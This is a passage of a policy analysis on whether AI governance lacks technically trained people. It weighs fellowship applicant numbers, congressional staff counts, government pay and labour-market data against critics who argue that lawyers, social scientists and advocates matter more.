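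The best support for the matching argument is that organisers named staffing as the main limit on their fellowships. In a January 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, the Horizon Institute for Public Service said that staff capacity was the biggest bottleneck to expanding its fellowship. Open Philanthropy had expected a similar problem in 2021. Its staff were somewhat unsure whether enough suitable people would apply, but they thought the likeliest reason for not repeating the programme was a lack of people to run it, since it took so much time. If experts were scarce or hosts reluctant, organisers would probably run out of applicants or placements before they ran short of staff.

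### Showing Congress what it is missing

Someone once compared Horizon's work to a dating app. Zwetsloot thought there was more to it, but agreed that many people with mutual interests "just aren't finding each other." The comparison fits employers who are already looking, but TechCongress started from the assumption that many congressional offices have never employed a technologist and don't know what one could do for them.

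TechCongress tries to create demand for technologists by placing one in a congressional office for a year. The theory is that the office will see how much better it handles technology with a technologist on staff, then create a permanent post and pay for it from its own budget. David Shorr, an independent policy expert, set out this theory in *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (2018), an evaluation based on interviews with ten fellows and seven of their supervisors. TechCongress judged its progress by whether committees and members' offices invested in technology specialists, and the clearest success was an office that kept its fellow on.

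One can test the theory by checking whether an office hires another technically trained person when a fellow leaves. Whether the office keeps the fellow is a weaker test, because it may keep someone who is good at the job and later replace them with a generalist. By 2018 two former fellows had stayed on in Senate offices, which was encouraging but too recent to show whether the theory was right.

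Shorr was less independent of the subject than an outside assessor would be. The Ford Foundation paid for the work, according to FedScoop's *Tech fellows provide value for members of Congress*, and Shorr explains that the project did not set out to judge performance or look for weaknesses, as an evaluation normally would. Still, one of the supervisors gave a different account of where demand comes from, saying that politicians follow the news and so will hire people for their technical expertise to the extent that the media cover technology. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified before Congress in April 2018, during Shorr's research, and many members struggled to question him effectively. Moore told FedScoop that the hearings had been "a game changer."

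The two accounts are compatible. A scandal may persuade a senator to hire a technologist, and a former fellow may be the obvious choice. But if publicity causes most of the new posts, their number will rise and fall with news coverage, and a funder who judges the fellowship by that number will give it too much credit.

In 2021 Moore told the House committee that Congress was hiring technical staff, including some former fellows. Moore also pointed to a new Technology and National Security Fellowship, which Congress had modelled on TechCongress and authorised in the defence act for 2020. The new programme is ambiguous evidence for the theory. It shows that Congress saw the value of temporary technologists, but its posts are also temporary, lasting one year in either the Department of Defense or a congressional office, and its stated aim is to increase the number of people with scientific and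 technical credentials whom the Department employs.

### Posts that don't exist

Introductions don't help when there are no positions to fill. One government official interviewed for Freedman Consulting's 2016 report had seen significant growth in the number of people able to do technical public work, but perhaps none in the number of positions. The official blamed leaders who didn't understand what such staff could achieve. Others said that when a city is short of money, technology projects lose out to more pressing needs. The lack of positions is therefore partly TechCongress' problem of offices that don't know what they are missing, but it is also a shortage of money, which demonstrating an engineer's value doesn't fix.

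Staff numbers in Congress and its support agencies fell substantially over several decades, mainly because Congress cut its own budget, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Until 1995, Congress also had an Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote reports for members on science and technology. An attempt to revive the office failed in 2018. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center favour better routes into Congress for scientists and engineers, but acknowledge that these won't close the whole gap.

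As Zwetsloot conceded to the Chronicle, fellowships are too small to replace permanent staff. Horizon has since tried to reach more people through the Career Accelerator, a part-time remote programme it started in 2025. The programme offers mentoring, help with applications and grants of up to $100,000 to people moving into AI policy. Its first two rounds served more than 60 participants and committed about $400,000, an average of under $7,000 each. Horizon says the core goal of both this programme and the fellowship is to maximise career transitions into technology policy. More transitions would bring more people into the field, but they will still need permanent jobs afterwards.

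Between 2022 and the start of 2026, Horizon placed a little over 80 fellows across Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. By comparison, the technology assessment team at the Government Accountability Office, which investigates and advises for Congress, added 80 publicly paid staff between 2019 and 2022, growing from 49 to 129, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Creating a Science and Technology Hub in Congress*. The two groups are not interchangeable, because the office's staff cover all of science and don't sit in a member's office the way a fellow does. The Federation, which wants Congress to build a larger science and technology hub, called the investment promising but not sufficient.

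## The sceptics' case: political skill and other expertise matter more

The advisers and the fellowships disagree about why technically trained people are missing from policy, but both expect policy to improve when more of them join. Some of those who doubt this are technically trained themselves, including a machine learning engineer who moved into governance, a computer scientist who studies technology policy, and a law doctoral student whose first degree was in AI.

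### Learning AI on the job

The engineer argued in a short forum post that governance work mostly doesn't require a technical background. In the engineer's view, it helps to know how AI companies operate: how they train, test and release a model, how their engineers think, and where those engineers get their news. A course in machine learning teaches none of this. Someone heading for policy would do better to ask a few engineers what their days are like, or to take a job at an AI company, technical or not.

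The engineer's example was watermarking. An adviser can learn from a few papers what a watermark is for and that no method was yet reliable, without having built one. The people who do badly call for watermarks but can't name a method or say how well it works, and some reading would fix that.

This is a quick opinion, given with few reasons, from someone who already has the technical background they say others can do without. Such a person may not notice how much that background helps when reading a paper on watermarking. But the argument is a problem for the least demanding version of the career advice. Horizon accepts coursework as proof of technical expertise, and if a course adds little, coursework shows interest more than usefulness. The argument also supports the value of experience inside an AI company, which engineers are among the most likely to have.

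Miles Brundage, who wrote the 2017 career guide, was managing a policy research team at OpenAI by the time of Brundage (2024), *FAQs and General Advice on AI Policy Careers*. The team included political scientists, lawyers, economists and philosophers as well as computer scientists. Brundage dislikes the label "non-technical" because it makes a set of separate skills sound like a fixed trait. These skills include mathematics, coding, knowledge of the jargon and research literature, and a sense of what is hard to build. The most important is an intuitive feel for what current AI can do, which comes from experimenting with many systems and which some people with technical credentials lack. Brundage also expects a person who starts from zero in one of these skills to gain a lot from the basics and less from each step after that.

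Learning the basics has become easier, too, because AI models can teach them. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) says the models are often excellent at explaining widely written-about legal and technical concepts. They may do poorly on specific factual questions unless the user supplies the relevant documents. Regulate Tech's *Tools, craft and career*, a 2026 podcast episode for people in technology policy, recommends using chatbots as tutors and says technical hurdles need no longer stop listeners.

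None of that makes a technical adviser unnecessary. But career advisers gave explaining compute thresholds as one example of what a modestly qualified person could do in Washington, and a chatbot can explain a well-documented concept like that well. It is less help to someone who doesn't know which specification of which chip to ask about.

Some programmes already start with people who work in policy. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, runs a fellowship that trains mid-career conservative staff in AI policy, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026). Samuel Hammond, the foundation's director of AI policy, described staff who arrive with no instructions except that their boss wants to do something on AI. An engineer could explain to them how a model works, but might not know which committee to approach or what the boss could get passed.

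Much of that knowledge comes only from being around the institution. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from the career advisers themselves, stresses that specific people in specific places make the policy. Brundage warns that a paper may be less useful if published in February rather than January, because its moment has passed. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology found it easier to hire policy people and teach them some AI. One TechCongress fellow credited activism more than engineering.

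The head of CeSIA, a French think tank on AI safety, went further in mid-2026 with *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. It argues that companies and governments already know of many sensible safety measures but aren't applying them, mainly because the people in charge don't believe there is a serious problem. It also estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers in the world have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. Meanwhile, of the 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

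On this view, the field needs advocates more than researchers. The author estimates that it has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in the United States. The author also argues that one expert briefing won't do much, citing a study in which long doorstep conversations, among the most effective forms of persuasion researchers have measured, moved attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. A minister's adviser with twenty other priorities will need to hear the case several times from people who don't work together. The author adds that AI may soon do much of the research, but it won't by default produce agreement among politicians.

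The author discloses an interest, since CeSIA does this kind of work, and the estimate about policymakers is a personal guess. The author's own meetings with officials also suggest that persuasion needs technical knowledge, and that a skilled lobbyist without it would have struggled. After Anthropic released Mythos, a model that drew attention to the risk of AI-assisted hacking, officials asked whether it was just hype. The author replied that the company had somewhat inflated the model's abilities but that the underlying trend was real. Some of the people responsible for AI in a government didn't know what a jailbreak was (a way of getting a model to ignore its restrictions).

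The advisers' best reply is that people need to build expertise and contacts before an issue gets everyone's attention. 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (2026) gives this advice because much policy changes during those short periods. 80,000 Hours expects such preparation to help most in technical domains, where often few experts will be present. The 2022 chip rule fits that description. Once officials have begun drafting an export control, it is too late for them to start learning how chips in a large cluster exchange data.

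Officials also need to stay in a post long enough to learn on the job. In Britain, they can move between posts too quickly, and the civil service values subject expertise less than it could, according to Civil Service World's *Policy professionals may face a skills gap in AI-augmented future*. The same article raises the concern that AI is taking over the basic tasks from which junior staff used to learn. Ministers may therefore get faster explanations from teams that are losing the ability to check them.

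These replies hold for specialists with years of knowledge, but a capable policy adviser could catch up fairly quickly with someone who has only a computing degree.

### Deference to technologists

Catching up matters less if officials hand the decisions to the experts. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, argued in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (2023) that American officials were doing this. He began with two Senate hearings in May 2023. By his account, uncertain senators at the hearing on AI oversight looked to three computer scientists for solutions. At the hearing on the government's own use of AI, most of the witnesses' proposals were about getting computer scientists into agencies.

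Mittelsteadt found the same pattern in the bodies that Congress had set up to shape AI policy. A robotics expert had directed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office. The members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence were all computer scientists, Silicon Valley insiders or officials from technical agencies. On the White House's National AI Advisory Committee, 22 of the 26 members were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wanted a new agency with "tech-savvy personnel" because legislators lacked the knowledge to write the rules themselves.

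The main example is a task force that Congress commissioned in 2020 to study a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers and students shared computing power and data. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts in AI or related fields. But the motive for the resource was largely economic, since people feared that computing costs kept everyone outside the big technology companies from innovating in AI. The task force's 104-page report explained in detail how to run the resource but covered the problem it was meant to solve in two paragraphs. An economist would have started by asking whether computing costs were a substantial barrier to entry, and Mittelsteadt points to market research suggesting that they mostly are not.

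This example is ambiguous. Congress had asked the task force to study how to create a resource, so the report's focus on plans may reflect the assignment as much as the members' training. The Biden administration had also given the task force an economist and a non-technical policy expert as extra staff, and the gap appeared anyway. Mittelsteadt may be right that advisers on the edge of a group have too little influence. But computing costs could be a minor obstacle for most firms and still prevent a university from training a large model. Mittelsteadt also does not call the resource a bad idea.

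The head counts have a different weakness, which is that they group executives and "insiders" with computer scientists. The three witnesses at the oversight hearing were Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist; and Christina Montgomery, a lawyer who was IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. They were not all computer scientists, so expertise in computer science cannot explain all the deference senators may have shown them. Some of what Mittelsteadt calls deference to technical expertise looks more like deference to the AI industry and to well-known commentators on it.

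On that view, independent technical staff could be a remedy. Transformer reported in June 2026 that company-sponsored briefings fill the gap where Congress lacks technical literacy. Meta had spent $26 million on lobbying in the previous year and Google $16.5 million, though not all of it on AI. Hammond gave the example of Nvidia, which has plenty of chip experts and a commercial interest in the rules on selling chips. A legislator whose own staff can question Nvidia's engineers has less need to take their word. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, wanted somebody who could help legislators "understand what they're not being told."

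Mittelsteadt would probably accept much of this. The essay cites a survey in which 87% of federal leaders saw significant gaps in their agencies' AI resources, and it says that most governance bodies still have too little technical capacity. Mittelsteadt objects to treating technologists as the only remedy, giving them the top posts, and letting them crowd out other people. Mittelsteadt wants Congress to stop requiring technical leadership by law and to train existing managers in AI. Agencies could also copy a State Department scheme that lets diplomats study a chosen technology for several years, with credit on their employment records and possibly better promotion prospects.

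A fellow who advises one senator for a year is therefore not the main target, but the same problem can arise on a small scale. If only one person in an office knows about AI, that person is likely to get questions about copyright and jobs as well as security. A cybersecurity engineer may know no more about the labour market than anyone else in the office, and colleagues may not realise it.

### What lawyers, economists and social scientists would add

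Other critics had a clearer example in Britain of a government recruiting one kind of expert. In September 2023 its Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Security Institute, reported that it was hiring technical AI experts "at start-up speed" and asked for more. Shannon Vallor, a professor of the ethics of data and AI, and Ewa Luger, who works on design informatics, replied in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*. They agreed that the government needed a great deal of technical expertise but argued that this alone could not achieve safety.

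Vallor and Luger base their argument on earlier failures. Engineers designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, and women died in crashes at higher rates. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, were less accurate on darker skin and missed dangerously low levels during the COVID pandemic. Vallor and Luger add that deceiving a person is often a hacker's best way into a system, so designing a good security protocol takes some psychology. They also credit mixed teams, including social scientists, philosophers and designers, with developing many of the methods for finding harm in AI systems, such as algorithmic audits.

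Vallor and Luger then turn to questions they don't consider technical at all. The government planned to discuss at its AI summit how to keep advanced systems aligned with "our values and intentions", and they asked whose values those were. An engineer can measure how often a model refuses a request, but has no special authority to decide which requests it should refuse.

Data & Society, a research institute in New York, calls the wider approach "sociotechnical". In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, Chen and Metcalf trace the word to a coal mine in Britain after the Second World War. The owner had brought in large machines that should have raised each miner's output. But the men had worked in small, stable teams paid by the weight of coal they dug, and the machines broke up those teams and took away the pride and rivalry that came with them. The miners slowed down and the gains disappeared.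 Researchers from the Tavistock Institute concluded that they had to study the machinery and the miners' social life as one system.

Oduro and Kneese (2024), in *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, deal more directly with government hiring. They describe two self-driving car crashes in which, according to federal investigators, the vehicles had suitable safety features but the human operators used them rarely or hesitantly. Inspecting the software alone would have missed the cause. They also cite housing audits in which researchers and community groups exposed discrimination against Black buyers and tenants. Algorithms now help decide many housing applications, and Oduro and Kneese want similar methods used to test whether the bias persists.

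They therefore ask the US government to advertise posts for people with purely humanities or social science expertise. Such staff could interview the people who use a system, run surveys and focus groups, and help affected communities take part in decisions about it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A conceptual model to guide AI risk governance strategies* would widen the range of expertise further. It lists organisational processes and professional training, as well as data sets and models, as places to intervene to reduce harm.

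The case for lawyers comes from inside the AI safety movement. A doctoral student with a first degree in AI wrote *The Case for Non-Technical AI Safety/Alignment Growth & Funding*, a 2022 forum post, while studying the use of AI-generated evidence in criminal cases. Much of that evidence was deeply flawed. The student was at first excited to know how to fix the systems, but then learned from the organisations involved that they knew how too, and hadn't done so because an unsafe system was quicker and cheaper to deploy.

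If that is typical, a better technical method won't help until somebody makes companies use it. To bring that about, the student wanted funding for lawyers to draft international agreements and work out how copyright and trade secret law obstruct transparency, and for campaigners to build public support. The work would have to start early because law develops slowly. To show this, the post traces English rulings on slavery from 1569 to 1763 and 1824, with each decision still affecting the next.

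Readers of the post objected that money for this already existed. Open Philanthropy had given more than $80 million in AI governance grants, and other funders had staff trained in law, economics and philosophy. The student conceded that the movement might be short of people rather than money, having met a lot of governance talent at law conferences and very little in effective altruist circles. The advisers also claimed a shortage of people, but of engineers rather than lawyers.

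A defender of technical recruitment can accept nearly all these examples. They show that engineers working alone miss things, which is a good reason to have other people work with them, but a particular government may still have too few engineers. A unit set up to test AI models has to hire people who can test them, while its ministry can usually find lawyers and economists among its existing staff. Even in the student's example, a regulator that ordered companies to repair their systems would need someone who could check that they had.

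### Where the two sides part

Much of this criticism targets a position the advisers don't hold. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* says that the work requires no single background, and it lists administrative law and economic policy among the useful specialities. Even 80,000 Hours' review of technical governance gives political and bureaucratic skills equal importance in policy jobs, and says that explaining ideas clearly often matters more than being at the research frontier. Nearly all the critics, in turn, say that governments need technical people, so the two sides largely agree on mixed teams.

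These sources disagree about whom to recruit next, because a funder who can pay for only one more fellow has to choose one kind of person. 80,000 Hours recommends people with quantitative training, the law student recommends lawyers, and the head of CeSIA wants at least as many advocates as researchers, perhaps three times as many. Most of them are asking for more people like themselves or their readers. Each claims that a particular kind of person is scarcest, but none cites vacancy figures to support the claim.

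Another disagreement is over whether to teach policy to technical people or AI to policy people. *An AI safety career switch postmortem*, a forum post, compares the people who connect researchers and officials to translators, who usually work from a language they have learned into their mother tongue. The post recommends that researchers who meet officials bring another researcher with policy experience. Taken literally, though, the comparison suggests that someone from policy who has learned about AI should explain it to a senator, while an engineer who has learned about policy would be better at telling researchers what the senator needs. Fellowships for technologists, however, mostly prepare them to work in offices like the senator's.

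Social scientists have run into a similar difficulty. Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025), in *Troubling translation*, used two case studies to argue that translating research for policymakers isn't enough and that meaningful relationships get it into AI governance. A year in a host office is a good way to form such relationships, which is a reason to place people in offices, but it applies to sociologists as much as to programmers.

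The disagreement least likely to go away is about what AI policy is for. The advisers worry mainly about catastrophes, and their examples (chip exports, stolen model weights and tests for dangerous abilities) all call for technical specialists. Vallor and Luger object that the British summit left out systems that were already harming people, and Data & Society's examples include housing discrimination and bias against disabled people. Someone who puts those harms first will want more social scientists. Better data on vacancies could show which experts are hard to hire, but it wouldn't settle which harms a government should deal with first.

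## Whether technically trained people are scarce in AI policy

Career advisers and funders who say that AI policy lacks technical people rely mostly on conversations. In 2023 several people in the field asked employers and specialists whom they needed. They named engineers and security experts, but mentioned other skills at least as often.

### What employers asked for

The most detailed account is based on interviews with a small number of people who hire for research organisations, think tanks and AI companies. All of these organisations wanted people to do policy development, which means turning a general aim into a concrete proposal that a particular government or company could carry out. Demand was high because chances to get useful policies adopted had become more frequent.

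The interviewer found few people who could do this work, because it takes two abilities that seldom go together: judging whether a policy would do more good than harm, and knowing how the institution that would carry it out really makes decisions. Posts at research organisations did not require a science or engineering background, although it helped to be comfortable with probability and statistics. Think tanks close to government found such a background useful, since their staff may have to learn quickly how a chip factory works.

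The interviewer also asked two specialists about technical work in governance. They said that technical researchers who could handle a question nobody had properly defined were in especially short supply. One example was how good decentralised training will get, where one AI model is trained across many separate sites instead of in a single data centre. To answer that, a researcher first has to decide which methods to consider, what would count as good and how far ahead to look. An organisation can pay a contractor to do a well-defined technical task, but much of the work here is deciding what the task is.

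That requirement is demanding and gives little support to the claim that policy organisations are short of people with modest credentials. The interviewer also warned that employers were describing the kinds of people they would probably look for in their next hiring round, and might not be hiring soon.

In December 2023, Open Philanthropy published *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See* (Hazell, 2023), a wish list of twelve kinds of people who might apply for its career grants. The grants pay for things like study, unpaid internships and time to change field. Three of the twelve have engineering, machine learning or security skills: a hardware engineer from a chip or cloud company, a machine learning researcher and an information security specialist. A fourth is a biologist who has worked on biosecurity policy.

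The other eight are a lawyer, an economist, a national security expert, an experienced Washington policy professional, an expert in setting standards, a writer suited to journalism, an academic who could found a research institute, and a good manager with at least ten years' professional experience. Hazell didn't require technical training of any of them, though some might have it, such as the academic, whose institute might study how to measure AI capabilities.

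The proportions don't mean much, because Hazell called the list a small selection and didn't say how many people of each kind the field needed. The descriptions are more useful, because they show that a new computing graduate would not fit any of the three technical profiles. The hardware engineer works for a company such as Nvidia or the chip manufacturer TSMC, and the security specialist has played a pivotal part in protecting a major technology company's data.

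Another set of conversations, with several AI governance professionals, gives more support to recruiting widely. The write-up listed five priority areas and the gaps in each. Tests for dangerous abilities needed strong engineers, and AI companies needed security professionals. Hardware knowledge was especially helpful for governing computing power, but even broad technical skills were useful there. One security professional wanted to hear from anyone who cared about existential risk and might be willing to learn the subject.

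The same professionals saw a need for people who had negotiated agreements between organisations, could communicate well, or had experience explaining technical ideas to policymakers. The writer admitted that the method was not rigorous and that the list probably gave too much weight to subjects the writer thought valuable.

80,000 Hours relied on unnamed experts in Washington for its claim that employers there seek out people with modest technical credentials. But employers can seek out a qualification that is easy to find. For an earlier article on American AI policy careers, 80,000 Hours had talked to three senior government officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, three congressional staffers and others. These people were well placed to notice whether their colleagues understood AI, but to show a shortage they would have needed to know whether posts were going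 unfilled.

These accounts are not fully independent. Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing power, commented on the write-up of the five priority areas, and 80,000 Hours sent its readers to him for more detail on why technical skills are useful. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) was one of the employers in the hiring interviews, and its director, Ben Garfinkel, gave the interviewer research guidance. Hazell's experts are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether they were some of the same people. The four sources may therefore reflect the view of one fairly small circle. That view is still some evidence, because the circle includes several of the field's specialist employers, who ought to know whom they find hard to hire.

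Those employers' needs may also have changed since 2023. In 2026, GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* listed operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and policy engagement professionals among the people most in demand. GovAI had a reason to stress those jobs, because it was advertising a fellowship aimed mainly at people who don't want to be researchers. Even so, an important employer in AI governance was telling applicants that some of the field's greatest needs were for work that doesn't depend on technical training.

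### Seven people out of 3,500

The best-known number in the debate, a count of congressional staff, comes from Travis Moore of TechCongress and began as a personal impression. In six years on Capitol Hill, Moore had met just a handful of staff with backgrounds in computer science and engineering, according to *Ex-Hill staffer aims to boost tech pipeline to Capitol Hill*, a Daily Herald interview from when Moore was still setting up the programme.

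In July 2018 Roll Call's *Tech Fellowship Expands After Embarrassing Facebook Hearing* (2018) reported Moore's claim that TechCongress had identified only seven legislative staff in the House and Senate with a technology background. A month later Marginal Revolution's *American government sentences to ponder* (2018) quoted Moore, who had "found just seven that have any formal technical training" among 3,500 legislative staff. By the time Moore testified to the House committee in 2021, the figure had risen to fewer than twenty, which Moore called a "best estimate".

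Moore did not explain the method on any of these occasions. The words "found" and "identified" suggest that TechCongress counted only the people it had come across, which would make seven a minimum. The increase by 2021 could mean that Congress had hired more technologists, including some former fellows, or that TechCongress had learned of more who already worked there.

The definition also changed. A "tech background" might mean several years as a programmer, while "any formal technical training" could cover a chemistry degree. The figure of seven is not believable under the second definition. Researchers at the Belfer Center found that many members' offices and committees already employed professionals from science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and they interviewed several. Both the figure and the Belfer Center's finding can be right if Moore was counting only people trained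 in computing. None of the Belfer Center's interviewees thought Congress had enough scientific and technical expertise to deal with emerging technology.

Moore's testimony gives another reason to suspect an undercount. Moore asked Congress to set up a public register of fellows and staff on loan from agencies, listing their areas of expertise, so that congressional staff could find the experts already working in Congress. If people inside Congress needed such a register, an outside organisation would surely have missed some of these experts too.

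But even a very poor count would support the claim that such people were few. If TechCongress had missed nine out of ten in 2018, the true number would have been 70, or 2% of legislative staff, in a Congress of 535 members. The figure is less useful for judging AI policy today because it covers technology of every kind, leaves out federal agencies and think tanks, and was last updated before ChatGPT came out. It also can't show a shortage, because an office with no engineer may never have tried to hire one.

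### A long queue and an empty desk

Moore's main evidence that there was no shortage of willing technologists was the number of applicants, and other programmes also drew many. New America's *Diversifying Congress, One Techie at a Time* (2016), an article adapted from TechCongress' blog, reports that TechCongress had 213 applicants for a first class of two fellows. Around the same time, a similar fellowship run by the Ford Foundation and Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, received 550 applications for six places.

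The recent figures are less well documented. Longterm Wiki reports that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, chose 29 fellows in 2025 from more than 5,600 applicants, or about 190 for each place. The wiki's check confirmed the number of fellows but not the number of applicants. Totals from Horizon and GovAI, broken down by applicants' training, would be much better evidence.

Congressional offices also competed for fellows. *How Congress Got Dumb on Tech*, a Washington Monthly article that TechCongress reposted, reports that the average TechCongress fellow in one year's class had offers from eight congressional offices, and that several senators made the pitch themselves. An office can make offers to several fellows, so there were not necessarily eight offices for each fellow. Still, both the technologists who wanted to work in Congress and the offices that wanted to host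 them outnumbered the fellowship's paid places, and that limit kept many of them from being matched.

The number of applicants per place can overstate the supply of candidates, partly because the same people apply to several programmes. Suppose 500 people each apply to the same six programmes, and each programme has 20 places. Each programme would have 25 applicants per place, but the six together would have 500 people for 120 places, or about four people per place.

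The other problem is that a total combines posts that are easy to fill with posts that are hard to fill. Suppose a government agency advertises 20 posts and attracts 800 applicants, or 40 for each post. Sixteen posts are for analysts with a computing degree who can write clearly. The other four are for engineers who can tell whether a new chip design would fall outside an export rule. The analyst posts attract 780 applicants, 200 of whom could do the work, so the agency fills all 16 and turns away 184 capable applicants.

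Only 20 people apply for the four engineering posts. Five have the right experience, but four of those withdraw when they see the salary. The agency hires the fifth and leaves three posts unfilled. It would be reasonable for a rejected analyst to conclude that the field is overcrowded and for the manager of the chip team to complain of a shortage. If an adviser responded by sending the agency another hundred computing graduates, it would have more applicants but still have three unfilled posts.

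Diana Gehlhaus, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguished two kinds of shortage in *The reality of America's AI talent shortages*, published in The Hill. In a true skills shortage, too few people have the skill, often because it takes years to acquire. A local shortage affects one employer or area and can result from low pay, poor hiring practices or unusually specific requirements. The imaginary agency has a local shortage, because four suitable engineers applied and a higher salary might have kept them. If only one engineer in the country could do the job, a higher salary would at best move that person from one employer to another.

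### Low pay and hidden staff

Congress in particular has had a problem with pay. New America reported that in 2016 a House member had about $1.25 million a year to run an office, spent about 74% of it on staff, and could employ no more than 18 people. A member who filled all 18 posts could therefore pay an average of roughly $51,000. Few experienced engineers would accept that for a permanent job.

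Large AI companies have widened the gap. Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and others offer salaries and shares that Congress can't match, according to Transformer. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that there was a "dearth of technical talent overall, but especially on the right". Most congressional offices want staff who share their politics, which reduces the number of engineers each office can hire from.

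The British government exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits so that it could attract top talent. When an employer has to set aside its own pay rules to recruit, that is better evidence of a shortage than an expert's opinion, at least for people who can test advanced models and at normal civil service salaries.

Horizon's pay hints at the same thing, though more weakly. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a notice on an effective altruism website, listed salaries for the 2026 class of $113,000 a year for fellows and $75,000 for junior fellows. Horizon's 2027 salaries are 15% higher for fellows but only 4% higher for junior fellows. The larger raise for fellows would make sense if experienced applicants were harder to attract, but Horizon may have had other reasons, and its fellows include people without technical training.

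Scott Kupor, director of the US Office of Personnel Management, said the government had "a real, acute shortage" of people with cutting-edge, modern technology skills (Nextgov/FCW, *How Trump’s OPM director wants to attract tech talent*, 2025). He was talking about federal technology work in general, which includes running the systems that pay benefits and collect taxes, and few of those jobs involve writing rules for AI.

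Kupor's statement also followed months of cuts in which the administration dismissed many of its own technologists. A shortage after such cuts is weak evidence about the number of technologists in the country, and some of those dismissed might have been willing to return. Kupor blamed the way government presents itself to young people and did not consider pay the "overarching problem". Others in the same article pointed to low starting salaries, slow hiring and the message the dismissals had sent.

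The government has since started a programme to bring in about 1,000 engineers for two-year terms, according to WTOP's *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year* (2026). It also told agencies to put technology recruits first in their hiring plans, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center of staffing* (2026). This is good evidence that the government wants more engineers, but again not that it wants them in AI policy.

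Some employers may report a shortage because they don't recognise the technical skills of people they already employ. The US Department of Defense had said publicly that it struggled to get AI talent and could not compete with private companies. In *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce*, Gehlhaus, Hodge and colleagues (2021) tested whether the department had more AI talent than its leaders realised. They interviewed 31 experts and examined personnel records from 2016 to 2020 for twelve civilian occupations. They concluded that the department had a capable AI workforce that it had failed to identify, value or use properly.

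The armed services had no common way of finding these people. Some relied on word of mouth, some looked at job categories or degrees, and one approach used machine learning to search personnel files for signs of digital skill. A commander could therefore easily ask for an outside expert while a suitable one worked in another unit.

But Gehlhaus and colleagues defined AI talent very broadly. They included acquisition staff and programme managers, as well as mechanical and aerospace engineers who could do AI work with a little more training. An aerospace engineer might learn to test a language model, but not in time for a department that needs one tested next week. Two-thirds of the interviewees came from the Army and the Air Force, and the researchers acknowledged that the sample was not representative.

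Two years later, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, found that the Department of Defense could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts required AI skills. The department therefore couldn't properly assess that workforce or forecast its needs. It may well have been short of AI specialists, but it had no reliable way to know how many it lacked, which undermines confident claims on either side.

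### Scarcity by level of training

The best independent data on supply and demand cover the whole American economy. CSET examined employment and wages between 2015 and 2019, reasoning that both should rise unusually fast if employers want more people than they can find. The results differed sharply between occupations, which is a good reason not to treat "technical people" as one group.

A shortage was likely among computer and information research scientists, whose jobs and pay had both grown extremely strongly. The work typically requires years of advanced study, so supply responds slowly to demand. They are the closest category in the data to people with research-level machine learning experience. If companies were already competing for them before 2020, a government unit offering less money would very probably have found them hard to hire. The British pay exemption also suggests a shortage.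 The case for a shortage at this level of training is reasonably good, but it rests on the wider labour market and one British employer, and nobody has shown how many AI policy posts need such a person.

CSET found much less evidence of a shortage of software developers and data scientists. Demand was high, but universities and other training routes seemed to be meeting it. In the article for The Hill, Gehlhaus noted that computer science and engineering had added more than 200,000 graduates between 2015 and 2018. Later in 2021, CSET's *U.S. AI Workforce Policy Recommendations* put it a little more cautiously, describing the evidence of a gap in these two occupations as "mixed". It found no notable gap for project managers or user interface designers.

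Reports have sometimes overstated CSET's findings. The claim that there is "little evidence" of a massive, urgent AI skills gap is a journalist's summary in Tech Brew's *The perceived AI “talent gap” may not be so big or urgent* (2021), which CSET reposted on its website. CSET's researchers said only that some groups were more likely than others to be in short supply, and did not declare any shortage. Open Philanthropy was CSET's main funder, so CSET had no obvious reason to play down a shortage of technical people that others in the same circle were announcing.

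The evidence therefore suggests that there is no general shortage of people with a computing degree or some coursework. Graduates are numerous, fellowships turn most applicants away, and the employers who described their needs in 2023 mostly wanted something more than a degree. According to Binghamton University, Horizon says it values attitude, abilities and knowledge more than formal credentials, which suggests that its hosts don't lack people with the credential. A particular office may still struggle to find a computing graduate who writes well, shares its politics and accepts its salary, but the degree is probably the easiest of those requirements to meet.

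The answer is less certain for experienced engineers. The market data suggest that the country was producing enough of them, but the data end in 2019, before the boom in generative AI. Government pay makes a shortage within government plausible, and Kupor's complaint is consistent with one. Yet TechCongress, which specifically recruits engineers, has had hundreds of applicants in a single year. To tell whether there is a shortage, someone would have to find out how many of those applicants had real engineering experience and would have taken a permanent job at a government salary.

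Newer data show how much the answer depends on who is counted. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, tried to separate people who build AI systems from the much larger number who use AI tools or whose jobs AI may change. They trained a classifier on about 1,000 job advertisements labelled by experts and many more labelled automatically. They then ran it on American advertisements from 2010 to early 2026 and combined the results with data from workers' profiles.

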